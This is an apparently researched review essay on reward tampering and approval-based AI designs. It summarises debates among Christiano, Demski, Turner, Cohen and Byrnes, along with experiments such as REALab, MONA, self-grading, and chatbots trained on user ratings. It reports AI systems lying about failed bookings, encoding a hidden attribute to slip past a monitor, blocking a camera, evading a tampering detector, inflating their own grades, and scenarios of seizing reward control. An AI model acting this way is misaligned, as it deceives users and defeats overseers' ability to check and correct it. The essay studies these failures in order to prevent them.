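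A machine whose goal is whatever the grader values today would also score persuasion at −2. But it would make its own plans to serve her values, however strange they seemed to her, whereas an approval-directed machine does only what it expects her to endorse. In *Act based agents*, Christiano argues that an approval-directed machine can get by with a poor understanding of people. With even a vague idea of what they want, it can tell that they wouldn't approve of being killed and would rather be asked than manipulated. If it asks, it can correct its other mistakes.

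The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the machine assigns a 1% chance to a half-finished bridge collapsing under a lorry, and the grader knows whether it will. If she rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, the expected rating is 0.99 for sending a lorry across and 0.01 for waiting, so the machine sends the lorry. If she instead rates a collapse −1,000, the expected rating for sending the lorry falls to about −9, so the machine waits.

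### A stand-in for the overseer

Demski raises two difficulties. One is that the machine can't consult the grader about everything, so it needs a learned model of her judgement, and someone has to make sure the model is right. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, points out that a person going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions a year. Nobody could hire enough people to check an AI's plans at that rate, and the plans might be expressed in a world model that people can't read. The machine will lay any plank that its model of the grader approves, even if the grader herself would reject it.

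The other difficulty is competing with systems that plan ahead. If the machine invents a cable made of a material nobody has heard of, the grader can't tell whether the cable is a good idea, and neither can an accurate model of her. Christiano accepts that these agents have only as much foresight as their users. He thinks users could still keep up, since they can spend days on a decision that took the AI seconds, get help from other AI systems, and delegate to people they trust.

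His research programme for this was iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). A person works with an AI's help, a new AI learns to imitate the pair, and the process repeats with the new AI as the helper. Byrnes doubts that this could produce a very powerful system but thinks approval direction may be worth saving, because people already do something like it.

In Byrnes's example, Alex takes pride in being honest and greatly admires Hugh, who thinks honesty is important. Alex would love Hugh's approval and might get it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. Hugh would be impressed once the trick had worked. But Alex imagines Hugh's reaction while he is still considering the trick, and the imagined Hugh is appalled. Byrnes attributes this to an innate drive he calls "Approval Reward", which gives people a pleasant feeling when they see themselves as someone they admire would want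 them to be. He concedes that Alex may have other motives that outweigh it.

The admired person doesn't have to understand the work. Byrnes says that someone might do string theory in a way they imagine a cartoon character would approve of, even though the character couldn't judge the physics. So an imagined overseer could perhaps reject a plan to lie about the new cable without knowing anything about the material, but the machine couldn't learn from this whether the cable was safe.

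Several commenters were unconvinced. One argued that people don't prove the problem is solvable if they also have trouble when their work is too hard for others to judge. This commenter also saw no way to correct an imagined approver whose opinions had drifted away from what is good. Another suspected that Alex avoids the trick partly because Hugh would turn against him if Hugh found out, and worried that an AI might come to want the approval of other AIs rather than that of people.

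Byrnes replied that he had no plan to offer, and that if a few people act this way some of the time, that is enough to show a brain can do it. He thinks some people act on their self-image even when they are sure that nobody will find out, or sure that the people they care about most will despise them for it. This reasonably answers the worry about being caught, but not the worry about drift. Alex's imagined Hugh is also a learned model, and Byrnes notes that the real Hugh may not value honesty at all.

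### Asking about one action while taking another

Suppose the machine learns from the grader's ratings of single actions. It can lay a beam, which she would rate at 1, or flatter her, which she would rate at 0. But flattery puts her in such a good mood that she adds 5 to her next rating. If she rates each action just after the machine takes it, flattery gets 5 and the beam gets 1, so the machine learns to flatter her.

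In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed drawing two actions independently from the machine's current policy at each step. The machine carries out one, asks the grader about the other, and learns only from her answer. If it flatters her half the time, her ratings are 2.5 too high on average, whichever action it asks about. Laying beams then gets an average rating of 3.5 and flattery gets 2.5, so the machine learns to lay beams. The difference remains 1 however often it flatters her.

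Uesato and colleagues prove their results for corruption that raises or lowers every rating by the same amount, which they acknowledge is too strong an assumption for many real settings. Suppose laying a plank and praising it raises the grader's rating of that one action from 0 to 5. If the machine does this with probability p, the grader's ratings of the action average 5p, which is higher than the beam's rating of 1 when p exceeds 1/5. The original plank plan has this kind of effect, since it changes what the grader thinks of planks in particular. Uesato and colleagues suspect that some guarantee may still hold as long as actions with this effect are rare.

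Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent reads its feedback from the distance between two blocks that it can push or throw, so it can give itself a better score by moving them. They counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent read ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

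| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, beyond its reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

Most of the improvement came before decoupling, when the agent began learning from approval of single steps instead of planning for future reward. The agent that learned from approval of its own actions tampered if it came across the blocks on its way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them. Decoupling removed most of this tampering, and the remaining 6% matches the rate for the agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% of episodes to 12%.

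The detector had caught all tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval didn't need its evaluator to recognise tampering. However, the evaluator was a program that Uesato and colleagues had trained on the true rewards, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent could change a person's mind.

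### Approval one step at a time

The bridge machine might also spread the plank plan over two days. On Monday it talks to the grader about lorries, which takes 1 off its reward. On Tuesday it lays the plank, which takes off another 1, and she gives it 10. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from both days, so it credits Monday's talk with a total of 8.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed to break this link. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". At each step, training maximises only

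rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for action a in state s, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. On Monday the grader sees no use in a talk about lorries, so it scores −1. Laying foundations also costs something on Monday, but she knows what they are for and adds approval for them. The machine can therefore learn to work towards a distant goal, as long as she can see how each step helps.

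Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to show that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent could still gain by misleading the grader about its current action. They hope that one-step tricks will be easier for people to detect and prevent.

In one of their experiments, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Its reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests it hadn't seen. The MONA model got less measured reward but wrote better code. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave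 room for improvement.

In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the summary's tone. It described a Welsh applicant's debts as very low relative to her income, but said that an otherwise identical English applicant had very little disposable income. When the researchers changed the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, but the MONA model's did not.

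The third experiment was a gridworld with a camera that ended the task once it detected a block falling into a hole. An agent that planned further ahead learned to obstruct the camera with one block and then push both blocks into the hole for extra reward, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

MONA's benefit disappeared when Farquhar and colleagues tried to make the approval more accurate. They stopped asking a model to judge each loan summary and gave the summary to a fixed copy of the decision-maker, using the reward for the copy's decision as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy, so nationality affected the decisions again. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good in advance, not on what happens afterwards. This rule is uncomfortable for an overseer, who would normally want to learn from results.

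Relying on present human judgement also limits what the agent can achieve. Farquhar and colleagues think a method like MONA would have trouble finding AlphaGo's move 37, because the move's value surprised the experts. They prove that MONA can do at least as well as an expert whose forecasts supply the approval, so it isn't restricted to copying people. But they don't recommend it for current systems, where they think the risks of ordinary training are still limited and closer monitoring would be a better first step.

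### Plans that fool the evaluator

The grader gave the plank plan −2 because she understood it. But a machine that searches through enough plans will probably find some that she overrates, just as a large search can find the mistakes in a machine's model of the river. This can happen even if she never meets the machine and isn't in its power. The same would be true of a model of her stored only in the machine's memory.

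Armstrong described an extreme case he called a siren world, a future that an AI has designed to look wonderful by whatever criteria people use to inspect it, while being terrible in ways they don't check. He then pointed out that if such futures are possible, an unrestricted search for the most attractive future can find one even if no one designed it to deceive. For example, the bridge machine might propose a bridge that will fall down in a year, in a proposal full of drawings, testimonials and happy drivers.

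Turner raised a related objection to agents that look for highly rated plans. Such an agent has a reason to look for mistakes in the evaluator's judgement, because an overrated plan serves its purpose as well as a good one. He would prefer an agent that cares about bridges directly, which is part of his wider case about what training can produce. A critic asked him to define the fault in a way that covers approval-directed agents but not the agents he favours. The request is fair because an agent that cares about bridges also has to evaluate its plans somehow, and can make mistakes in doing so. Of the two, though, only the agent that cares about bridges has a reason to check a plan that looks too good.

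Christiano hoped to avoid the problem by making the search itself approval-directed. The grader would disapprove of a search for proposals that confuse her, so the machine wouldn't carry one out. But the machine has to somehow predict what she would think of each step in its reasoning, and it can't stop for approval every time it moves a number in memory. At some level it has to rely on procedures that nobody checks individually.

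### Sampling instead of maximising

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, limits the search. It starts from a distribution of plans that people trust, such as the proposals the company's engineers might make, ranks these by estimated value, and samples from the top fraction q. In the gridworld with one corrupt tile, a quantilising agent picked at random from the tiles that seemed good enough.

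If a plan drawn from the trusted distribution has a probability c of causing a catastrophe, then a plan drawn from the top fraction has a probability of at most

c/q.

In the worst case, the grader rates every catastrophic plan above every good one, so they are all in the top fraction from which the machine samples. Suppose 1 in 100,000 engineers' proposals would be disastrous. If the machine samples from the top-rated 1%, the risk is at most 1 in 1,000. If it samples from the top-rated 1 in 100,000, the limit rises to 1 and guarantees nothing.

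The machine therefore gives up some performance for a guarantee that holds even if nobody recognises the dangerous plans. However, the guarantee depends on c, and nobody can measure the rate of disasters among plans they can't evaluate. Farquhar and colleagues object that it is hard to choose the right distribution and decide how far up the ranking the machine should go. The method may also be too cautious to find unusual designs. If engineers would propose the new cable only once in a billion attempts, sampling from the best 1% of proposals will rarely find it.

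### No final level of feedback

Approval direction and quantilisation each rely on something that people have to get right, such as the overseer's judgement or the trusted distribution. In *Learning Normativity*, Demski (2020) looks for a system that could treat any such input as mistaken. He compares the task to a child learning a language. The child hears errors, teachers sometimes give wrong corrections, and the rules of grammar have exceptions. No single source defines correct usage, yet children learn it, and some grow up to write better than their teachers.

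Designers usually respond to a flawed measure by having the machine learn the human values they can't write down. If they can't specify how it should learn them, they have it learn that too. Each added level of learning seems to help, but somebody still has to specify a new rule, and a capable machine may exploit mistakes in that rule. Demski wants the machine to accept corrections at every level, including corrections to how it interprets corrections.

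He also wants people to be able to correct a machine's reasoning as well as its actions. In a comment, he traces manipulation to a model that predicts feedback accurately but treats human values as whatever people say they are in their feedback, which is the problem of quoted values again. More ratings of bridges won't refute this model, but people could tell the machine directly that this way of thinking is wrong.

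Rejecting hypotheses one at a time isn't enough. Suppose the machine assigns 60% probability to "success means a bridge", 20% to "success means a mark in the file" and 20% to "success means a mark in the backup file". If the company rejects the file hypothesis, its 20% is divided between the other two in proportion to their probabilities, under the usual rules of probability, so the backup-file hypothesis rises to 25%. Demski would like the machine to conclude that the backup-file hypothesis is suspect for the same reason.

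He proposed a recursive form of quantilisation that could learn such lessons. The revised version, in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (Demski, 2020), selects question-answering systems. Each system can solve ordinary problems and can also give a rule for scoring other systems and a distribution of systems that is safe to sample from. People supply the first scoring rule and the first safe distribution, and the method quantilises to get an improved set of systems. It then draws two systems from this set, takes a scoring rule from one and a safe distribution from the other, and quantilises again. It repeats this until another round makes no difference.

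No system judges itself. People's feedback always shapes the first round in a simple, literal way, but later rounds can interpret it with more understanding. If the grader writes "weird" beside a design, a later system might work out whether she meant "unusual" or "bad".

However, *Recursive Quantilizers II* doesn't explain how to stop the risk from growing with each round. Suppose the first safe distribution has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a catastrophe and each round samples from the top 10%. The risk is at most 1 in 10,000 after the first round. If each new distribution inherits the risk of the last, the limit rises to 1 in 1,000 after the second round and reaches 100% after the fifth. Demski hopes that each round would also get better at recognising catastrophes. If each round added half as much risk as the one before, for example, the total would stay below twice the first round's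 risk. But he doesn't know how to show that the improvement would be fast enough.

The systems' values might also drift. One bad scoring rule can select a bad system, which then supplies the next scoring rule, and nothing in the procedure necessarily corrects the drift. Demski expects many value systems to be as consistent as the intended one and to reinforce themselves in the same way. Systems with those values could be more common in the starting distribution than good ones, in which case sampling from the top-scoring systems would not be safe even in the first round.

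In a comment, he suggests sampling only small changes to the present system and requiring each new system to be better in every important respect, perhaps with half the previous chance of catastrophe. If the procedure can't find such a system, it stops. But it is hard to say which changes are small. A system might keep its own values but recommend a successor with the opposite ones. The existing systems would also estimate the chance of catastrophe, so one bad estimate could undo the protection.

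People could intervene during the process, but Demski warns that a partly improved system might stop listening to them on matters where it is sure they are wrong. He came to suspect that quantilisation was the wrong starting point, though he kept the aim of learning at every level.

A commenter doubted that the aim was necessary, since people may never be able to give useful feedback more than a few levels up. Demski answered that the machine should work out what they would have said with better working memories. The commenter preferred systems that revert to a safe routine outside a list of approved situations. People would extend the list as they gained confidence. Such systems would be easier to build, and a mistake would more often leave them useless than dangerous. Demski worried that even a system slightly more capable than any person, with slightly wrong values, could gradually change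 what people want or steer the research meant to correct it.

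## The objection that trained agents do not aim at reward

The bridge machine would rewrite its reward function because its designers built it to predict the reward from each plan and pick the plan with the highest. Most designers today instead train a neural network, and the training algorithm uses reward to adjust the network's settings. Turner argued in 2022 that an agent trained this way need not aim at reward, or even represent it. If he is right, many of the designs described so far guard against an agent that ordinary training is unlikely to produce.

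### What reward does to a network

Turner's argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust a network to make actions that led to reward more likely in similar situations. The algorithm uses the reward to make this adjustment, but the network itself may never receive the reward as an input.

His example is someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the pizza, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". If the person had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", that thought would have grown stronger too, and with enough repetition they might come to live for reward. But eating pizza doesn't automatically produce thoughts about reward.

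Turner also imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever made the robot notice the rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot learns how the button works. If it pressed the button, it would become more likely to do so again, and Turner asks why a robot that has learned to tidy up would want that. A robot that thinks ahead has a reason to refuse, because it would put away less rubbish if it came to care about the button. Turner therefore expects ordinary training to produce the restraint of an observation-utility agent without anyone first installing the right utility function.

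On this view, Dewey was wrong to say that reinforcement learners maximise expected reward "by definition", although the statement is true of his formula and of AIXI. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but he doubts that any real training process leads towards AIXI.

Turner also answers two arguments that training should produce reward-seekers anyway. The first is that training selects for whatever earns the most reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. He replies that evolution selected for whatever left the most descendants, yet most people don't make having descendants their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that accompanies reward in training. If agents earn reward by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, an agent that heads for red objects will earn as much as one that wants reward.

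The second argument appeals to theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms will find the most rewarding behaviour. Turner says that, by this reasoning, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually force you to go and take it. But the theorems assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, and a person who did that would soon die.

### Which values form first

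For Turner, the practical question is which sequence of rewards would build good values into an agent. He is confident that skilful training on human ratings can do it. Much depends on timing, because an agent that comes to care about diamonds before it knows about its training may keep that goal when it finds out. So he would keep the button away from the robot until it can foresee how pressing the button would change it.

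A small calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Take a learner that can build a bridge, for a score of 6, or rewrite its reward function, for 99. It rewrites with probability p and stores its preference as log-odds. On average, a standard policy-gradient rule changes that preference in proportion to

p(1 − p)(99 − 6).

When p is one half, this comes to about 23. If long practice at building has reduced p to one in a million, it comes to about 0.00009, because the learner almost never receives the 99. But as long as p is above zero, the average push is still towards rewriting, so with enough training this learner would learn to rewrite. Turner's argument therefore works best for an agent that understands what a rewrite would do and deliberately avoids it.

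### What feedback cannot penalise

Demski replied to Turner in the comments under his own post. He agreed about Dewey, and called the claim that such agents seek reward by definition a false explanation of why wireheading is a concern. His own explanation has three steps:

1. Training favours some possible models over others by giving them better results on the feedback.
2. A model that accurately represents the process that issues the feedback, such as the grader and her file, will predict the feedback at least as well as an equally competent model that represents bridges.
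3. Feedback on the agent's outputs therefore can't penalise the first model relative to the second.

This extends the argument about the label hypothesis to reinforcement learning. The extended argument shows that the feedback gives a trained agent no reason to avoid aiming at the feedback itself, but not that the agent will aim at it.

Turner objected to the second step. He said that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever influenced the actions that earned reward. In his view, this differs from choosing between hypotheses about where reward comes from, because a motive is not a prediction.

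That is a fair complaint about the wording, but Demski's argument holds even if no part of the network predicts reward. As with the labelled films, the grader's mistakes can only favour the wrong aim, so reward strengthens the motive of pleasing her at least as much as the motive of building bridges. Which motive prevails may then depend on how the network started and what it learned first, so Turner's point about timing matters here too.

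### Does the order of training matter?

Turner suggested that updates towards caring about the training process could be "gradient-starved". Once an agent earns full reward by seeking diamonds, the algorithm has little left to correct, so it hardly strengthens a motive that appears later.

Demski disagreed, though with low confidence. He had in mind mathematical work on large networks, in which training changes the parameters so little that the effects of the changes roughly add together. Each piece of data then pushes the network in about the same direction whenever it arrives. On that picture, all the hypotheses are present from the beginning, and a hypothesis gains little by arriving first.

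Turner thought this argument proved too much. If an agent cares about diamonds, finds out about its training, and sets its own learning rate to zero before the next update, no later evidence can change its goal. The case is extreme, but it shows that the order of evidence matters for an agent with any control over its own learning.

Demski acknowledged that his account might fit language models better than reinforcement learners. This is likely, because designers choose the text that a language model learns from, while a reinforcement learner's own actions determine much of what it experiences. In the calculation above, a machine that never rewrites its function never has the experience that would teach it to do so. The order of training can therefore matter even if the updates are additive.

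He also accepted that it might help to fix certain values before a system is sophisticated enough to model its training, but he had trouble imagining powerful tools for doing so.

### Knowing what to teach

Demski also replied that designers need two theories, one of what they hope to teach an agent and one of how training will teach it. He thought Turner was dismissing the first in favour of the second.

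Suppose the bridge company tries to prevent wireheading by training alone, punishing the machine for touching its reward function and rewarding it for leaving the function alone. This does nothing about the plan to talk the grader into accepting a plank. Someone who had tried to write down what the machine should aim at would be more likely to notice the gap. Demski predicts more generally that if nobody has a formal model of what the training is meant to teach, there are probably easy failures that it hasn't addressed.

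Turner argues that a reward function need not describe the designers' goal. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may give it a treat for lifting its front paws, so rewards can differ from the goal and still teach it. But the trainer knows what she wants the dog to do and when it has got it wrong. Demski is asking for that kind of knowledge about human values, so he and Turner disagree less here than they seem to.

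### The case for reward-seeking

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a very advanced agent would end up trying to control its reward. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using the example of a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward.

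The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. In the "distal" model, the reward is the number on the box. In the "proximal" model, it is the number the camera sees. Both models fit the rewards so far, but the agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the distal model is wrong. The agent then maximises the number the camera sees, and its best plan is to gain permanent control of the camera and of anyone who might interfere. Cohen and Hutter conclude in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

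The argument has six assumptions, which in plain terms are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about how its surroundings work, including where reward comes from, at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, weighing the costs and benefits of finding out more.
3. It has no strong initial bias against the proximal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
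5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker opponent, such as humanity, if winning is possible.

Cohen doesn't think these assumptions hold for every agent. A chess program that has only seen chessboards would violate the third, because "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler explanation than one that includes a planet with a computer on it that records wins. He has also designed an agent that violates the second by assuming the worst about unfamiliar plans and asking a human mentor to act when every option looks bad.

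Correcting the agent doesn't easily break the third assumption. Suppose people press a button to mark a reward as false whenever something blocks the camera. The proximal model only has to change to "what the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button". Cohen thinks enough corrections of this sort might make the proximal model too complicated for the agent to consider, and would like someone to find out whether they would.

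Turner and his collaborator Quintin Pope mainly reject Cohen's use of the first assumption, which he takes to mean that the agent will investigate the source of its reward in order to get more. Turner can accept that a capable agent will understand its reward and still deny that this gives it a motive to pursue it. One of Cohen's readers compared such an agent to a monk who knows that narcotics would feel better than any meditation but avoids them because they would change what he cares about. The experiment with the paper would also be pointless for an agent that wants bridges, since the answer doesn't matter to it.

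This doesn't make the agent safe. Pope remarked that even without caring about reward, it would probably still want control of the reward button, to stop people from changing its values.

Cohen answers by imagining an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must treat the score as evidence of what counts as success, work out what raises the score, then do it. He doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person, across many kinds of task, without trying to.

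The example shows that a general agent must sometimes learn what to aim at from a signal, as must an assistant that takes instructions, but not that the agent would rather tamper with the scoreboard than play. People often learn new games from the score without wanting to edit it. Cohen would describe such people as strongly biased towards the distal model. In his terms, an agent that "just wants to win at chess" is convinced that reward comes from winning. Put that way, Turner expects the third assumption to fail for well-trained agents, while Cohen expects it to hold for any agent that already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers to do its job.

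Turner also cites people as evidence that trained agents need not aim at reward, since people learn partly by reinforcement and mostly don't wirehead. Cohen replies that people have desires that reinforcement didn't teach them, such as attraction to others before any romantic experience, so their restraint is weak evidence about a machine whose only source of goals is reward. He is also unconvinced by the comparison with evolution, because evolution is slow and acts only through lives that people actually live, so it has had no time to prepare us for sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy on hypothetical cases like that and correct it beforehand. If the model predicts the output of a rewritten reward function, an agent trained this way could learn that the rewrite yields a reward of 99 without trying it.

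### Agents that keep learning

Byrnes takes a position in between. He studies agents that plan with a model of the world and go on learning as they act. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, he says that such an agent judges its plans by a learned value function, so he agrees with Turner that it doesn't judge them by reward. The value function and the reward can differ. Many people, like Hibbard with methamphetamine, refuse an addictive drug that would be rewarding. Some addicts take naltrexone, which Byrnes describes as editing their own reward function to match their values.

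This should worry a designer who relies on reward to correct an agent. If the agent's value function assigns a high value to a plan to copy itself out of the laboratory, the reward that would have corrected that estimate comes after the agent has left.

Byrnes disagrees with Turner about what happens over time, arguing that each new reward brings the value function closer to the reward function, including its mistakes. Suppose the bridge machine avoids the rewrite because it values it at −1, but a fault rewrites the function and the machine receives 99. A common learning rule moves an estimate part of the way, say a tenth, towards what the agent has just received. The rewrite's value then rises from −1 to 9, above the 6 for building. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes calls this "over-sculpting" and treats wireheading as a special case.

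Byrnes thinks that simply stopping updates to the agent's desires at some point is too crude a remedy, because it causes the opposite problem. The agent's desires then depend on the path its training happened to take, and the agent has to extend them to ideas it hadn't met when learning stopped. If early values persist, as Turner hopes, early mistakes will persist too.

Byrnes also blames what he calls "behaviorist" reward functions, which depend only on visible behaviour and the state of the world. Such a function can't penalize an undetected lie, so the agent learns to avoid getting caught. He thinks human social drives respond partly to what a person is thinking, and that designers may need rewards that do the same.

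He doesn't apply all of this to current language models, which he thinks get most of their behaviour from imitating human text. But he expects the problem to grow as reinforcement learning contributes more of their ability.

### Telling the views apart

By 2025 Turner thought reward-seeking was more likely than he had in 2022. He had reasoned that agents would learn about reward too late for it to become their main goal. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have thoughts about it that reinforcement learning can strengthen. That text also describes clever AIs as seeking reward, and the models may act accordingly. Turner now thinks designers could easily produce reward-seeking on purpose, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

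Turner's critics think more systems aim at reward than he allows. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question asking for proofs or experiments, reports the writer Gwern's objection that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward the target. Turner had limited his main claim to policy gradients, and he suspects that whether an agent aims at reward depends on how much of its computation is search when it acts. An agent that searches for plans with the highest predicted reward closely fits Dewey's formula.

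Some evidence that seems relevant doesn't show which view is right. A coding model that writes the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem has found a loophole in the task, which all of the views predict. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" may be speaking loosely, repeating phrases from its training text, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

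Turner has proposed a stricter test, in which an agent has a clear choice between reward without a finished task and a finished task without reward. He would consider himself wrong if an agent from standard training, with no instruction to maximise reward, chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tried to influence the reward signal itself. Researchers could check whether reinforcement had caused this by repeating the test on a model trained without text about AI.

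Researchers could also test whether timing matters by training two agents on the same tasks, giving one access to its reward function at the start and the other only after it had become good at the work. Turner's argument implies that the second would be much more likely to leave the function alone. If timing matters as little as Demski suspected, the two should end up alike. Byrnes's account suggests then rewriting the function for the second agent a few times, letting it continue learning, and seeing whether its good behaviour lasts.

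None of these tests would detect an agent that aims at the grader's verdict. One of Turner's readers observed that recent models seem to aim to solve "the task", in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. An agent like that might pass Turner's test by giving up the reward to satisfy the grader. The bridge company could detect it by disconnecting the reward and offering the machine a choice between a sound bridge that the grader will wrongly reject and a plank that she will wrongly accept. If the machine chose the plank, it would have taken quoted values as its goal, even though it was not seeking reward.

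## What trained systems have done

Most experiments on trained systems test whether a system will tamper when tampering increases its reward, and often it does. They don't offer a choice as clear as the one between a sound bridge and an approved plank, so they don't show why it tampers. The system might be pursuing reward, trying to pass the task as written, or only repeating a habit that training strengthened.

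These explanations make different predictions when circumstances change. A system that aims at reward should stop using a cheat that it knows will earn no reward. A system that aims at a pass should still cheat if that gets it the pass. A system that cheats only from habit may repeat an old trick even when it believes the trick will fail.

### Moving the reward

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built the simulated world in which Uesato and colleagues later reported testing decoupled approval. Moving one of the world's two blocks spoils the agent's next feedback reading, while moving the other spoils all later readings.

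An agent whose reward came from the blocks went straight to them and carried them away, ignoring the apples it was supposed to collect. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone. It didn't jam its feedback to make the demonstrator easier to copy, though in theory it could have.

The first result shows that a neural network can learn to tamper from reward alone. It doesn't test Turner's prediction that an agent which already cares about apples would leave the blocks alone, because these agents could reach the blocks from the start of training. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to tell active tampering from carelessness. An agent that explores at random will sometimes bump into a block, so they recommend comparing an agent's behaviour and true score with those of a baseline agent.

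Later experiments gave language models more direct control over their reward. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained two small models to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news stories. In one condition, a model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received the grade as its reward. In another, it graded itself the same way, but its reward depended on an outside measure of the answer. A control model didn't grade itself.

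When Africa and Ting let a model grade its own summaries and used the grades as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed near 0.05. The control's reward and measured quality were both about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 on average when they set the reward and by 0.55 when they had no effect on it, so letting the grades set the reward accounts for about 0.37 of the inflation. The rest may be partly an artefact of measuring quality by word overlap with a reference summary, since a good summary in different words can score badly.

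On classifying reviews, where the right answer is clearer, grade inflation was only about 0.20. One model still got about 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so learning to cheat didn't always stop a model from learning the task.

A habit is enough to explain all this, because a high grade always brought a high reward. The model needn't know that it is in training. One could test for more than a habit by telling the trained model that its grades no longer count and checking whether it still inflates them.

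Models that grade their own answers don't necessarily inflate the grades. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) trained language models to predict the score an outside judge would give their answers. About 160 examples brought the models' grades noticeably closer to the judge's, and the improvement held with judges not used in training. But if the judges share a mistake, this method teaches the model to make it too.

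### Winning over users

Kumar and colleagues expected tampering to be harder to avoid when an agent's task brings it into contact with the source of its feedback. An agent can collect apples without going near the blocks that carry its feedback, but an assistant has to talk to the person who rates it in order to help them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose earlier safety training made it behave well in nearly all their settings. It began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of the new training.

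In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what the tool had done. The chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether they really wanted to go. The lie resembles the bridge machine's screen because it corrupts what the grader sees without changing what she wants.

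In another setting, simulated users were undecided about doing something harmful, such as smoking for the first time. Those who went ahead had a pleasant experience, which raised their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead. This is closer to feedback tampering, because the chatbot changed the state of the person who rated it. Williams and colleagues concede that the set-up is unrealistic.

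One experiment used a therapy setting in which some users rewarded a chatbot for encouraging violence, theft or drug abuse. When only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else proper advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

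Williams and colleagues then had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, which it hadn't done during training. It nearly always justified harmful replies as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning". If the written reasoning shows how the chatbot chose its replies, the chatbot wasn't aiming at ratings. But they warn that what a model writes doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

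The result is some evidence against the hope that early training will protect an agent from later rewards. But a model this small probably can't foresee how a thumbs-up will change it, so we can learn little from the experiment about an agent that understands its training and tries to protect its values.

### Fooling the scorer

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for testing whether a detector can catch a system that fools several measurements at once.

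One dataset represents the diamond in the vault with short computer programs. In each program, some lines represent protecting the diamond, others represent attempts to steal it, and three checks at the end test for its shine, hardness and name. In a "fake positive", the program passes all three checks even though the diamond is gone.

The detector can learn from 5,000 trusted examples, in which the checks are right, and 20,000 untrusted ones, in which they may be wrong. The untrusted examples stand for behaviour too complicated for people to follow, so the detector doesn't get the true answers for them. Of the untrusted examples, 40% are real positives and 10% are fake positives, so when all three checks look good, they are wrong one time in five. The detector can't learn to spot the fakes from the trusted examples alone, because those contain no tampering.

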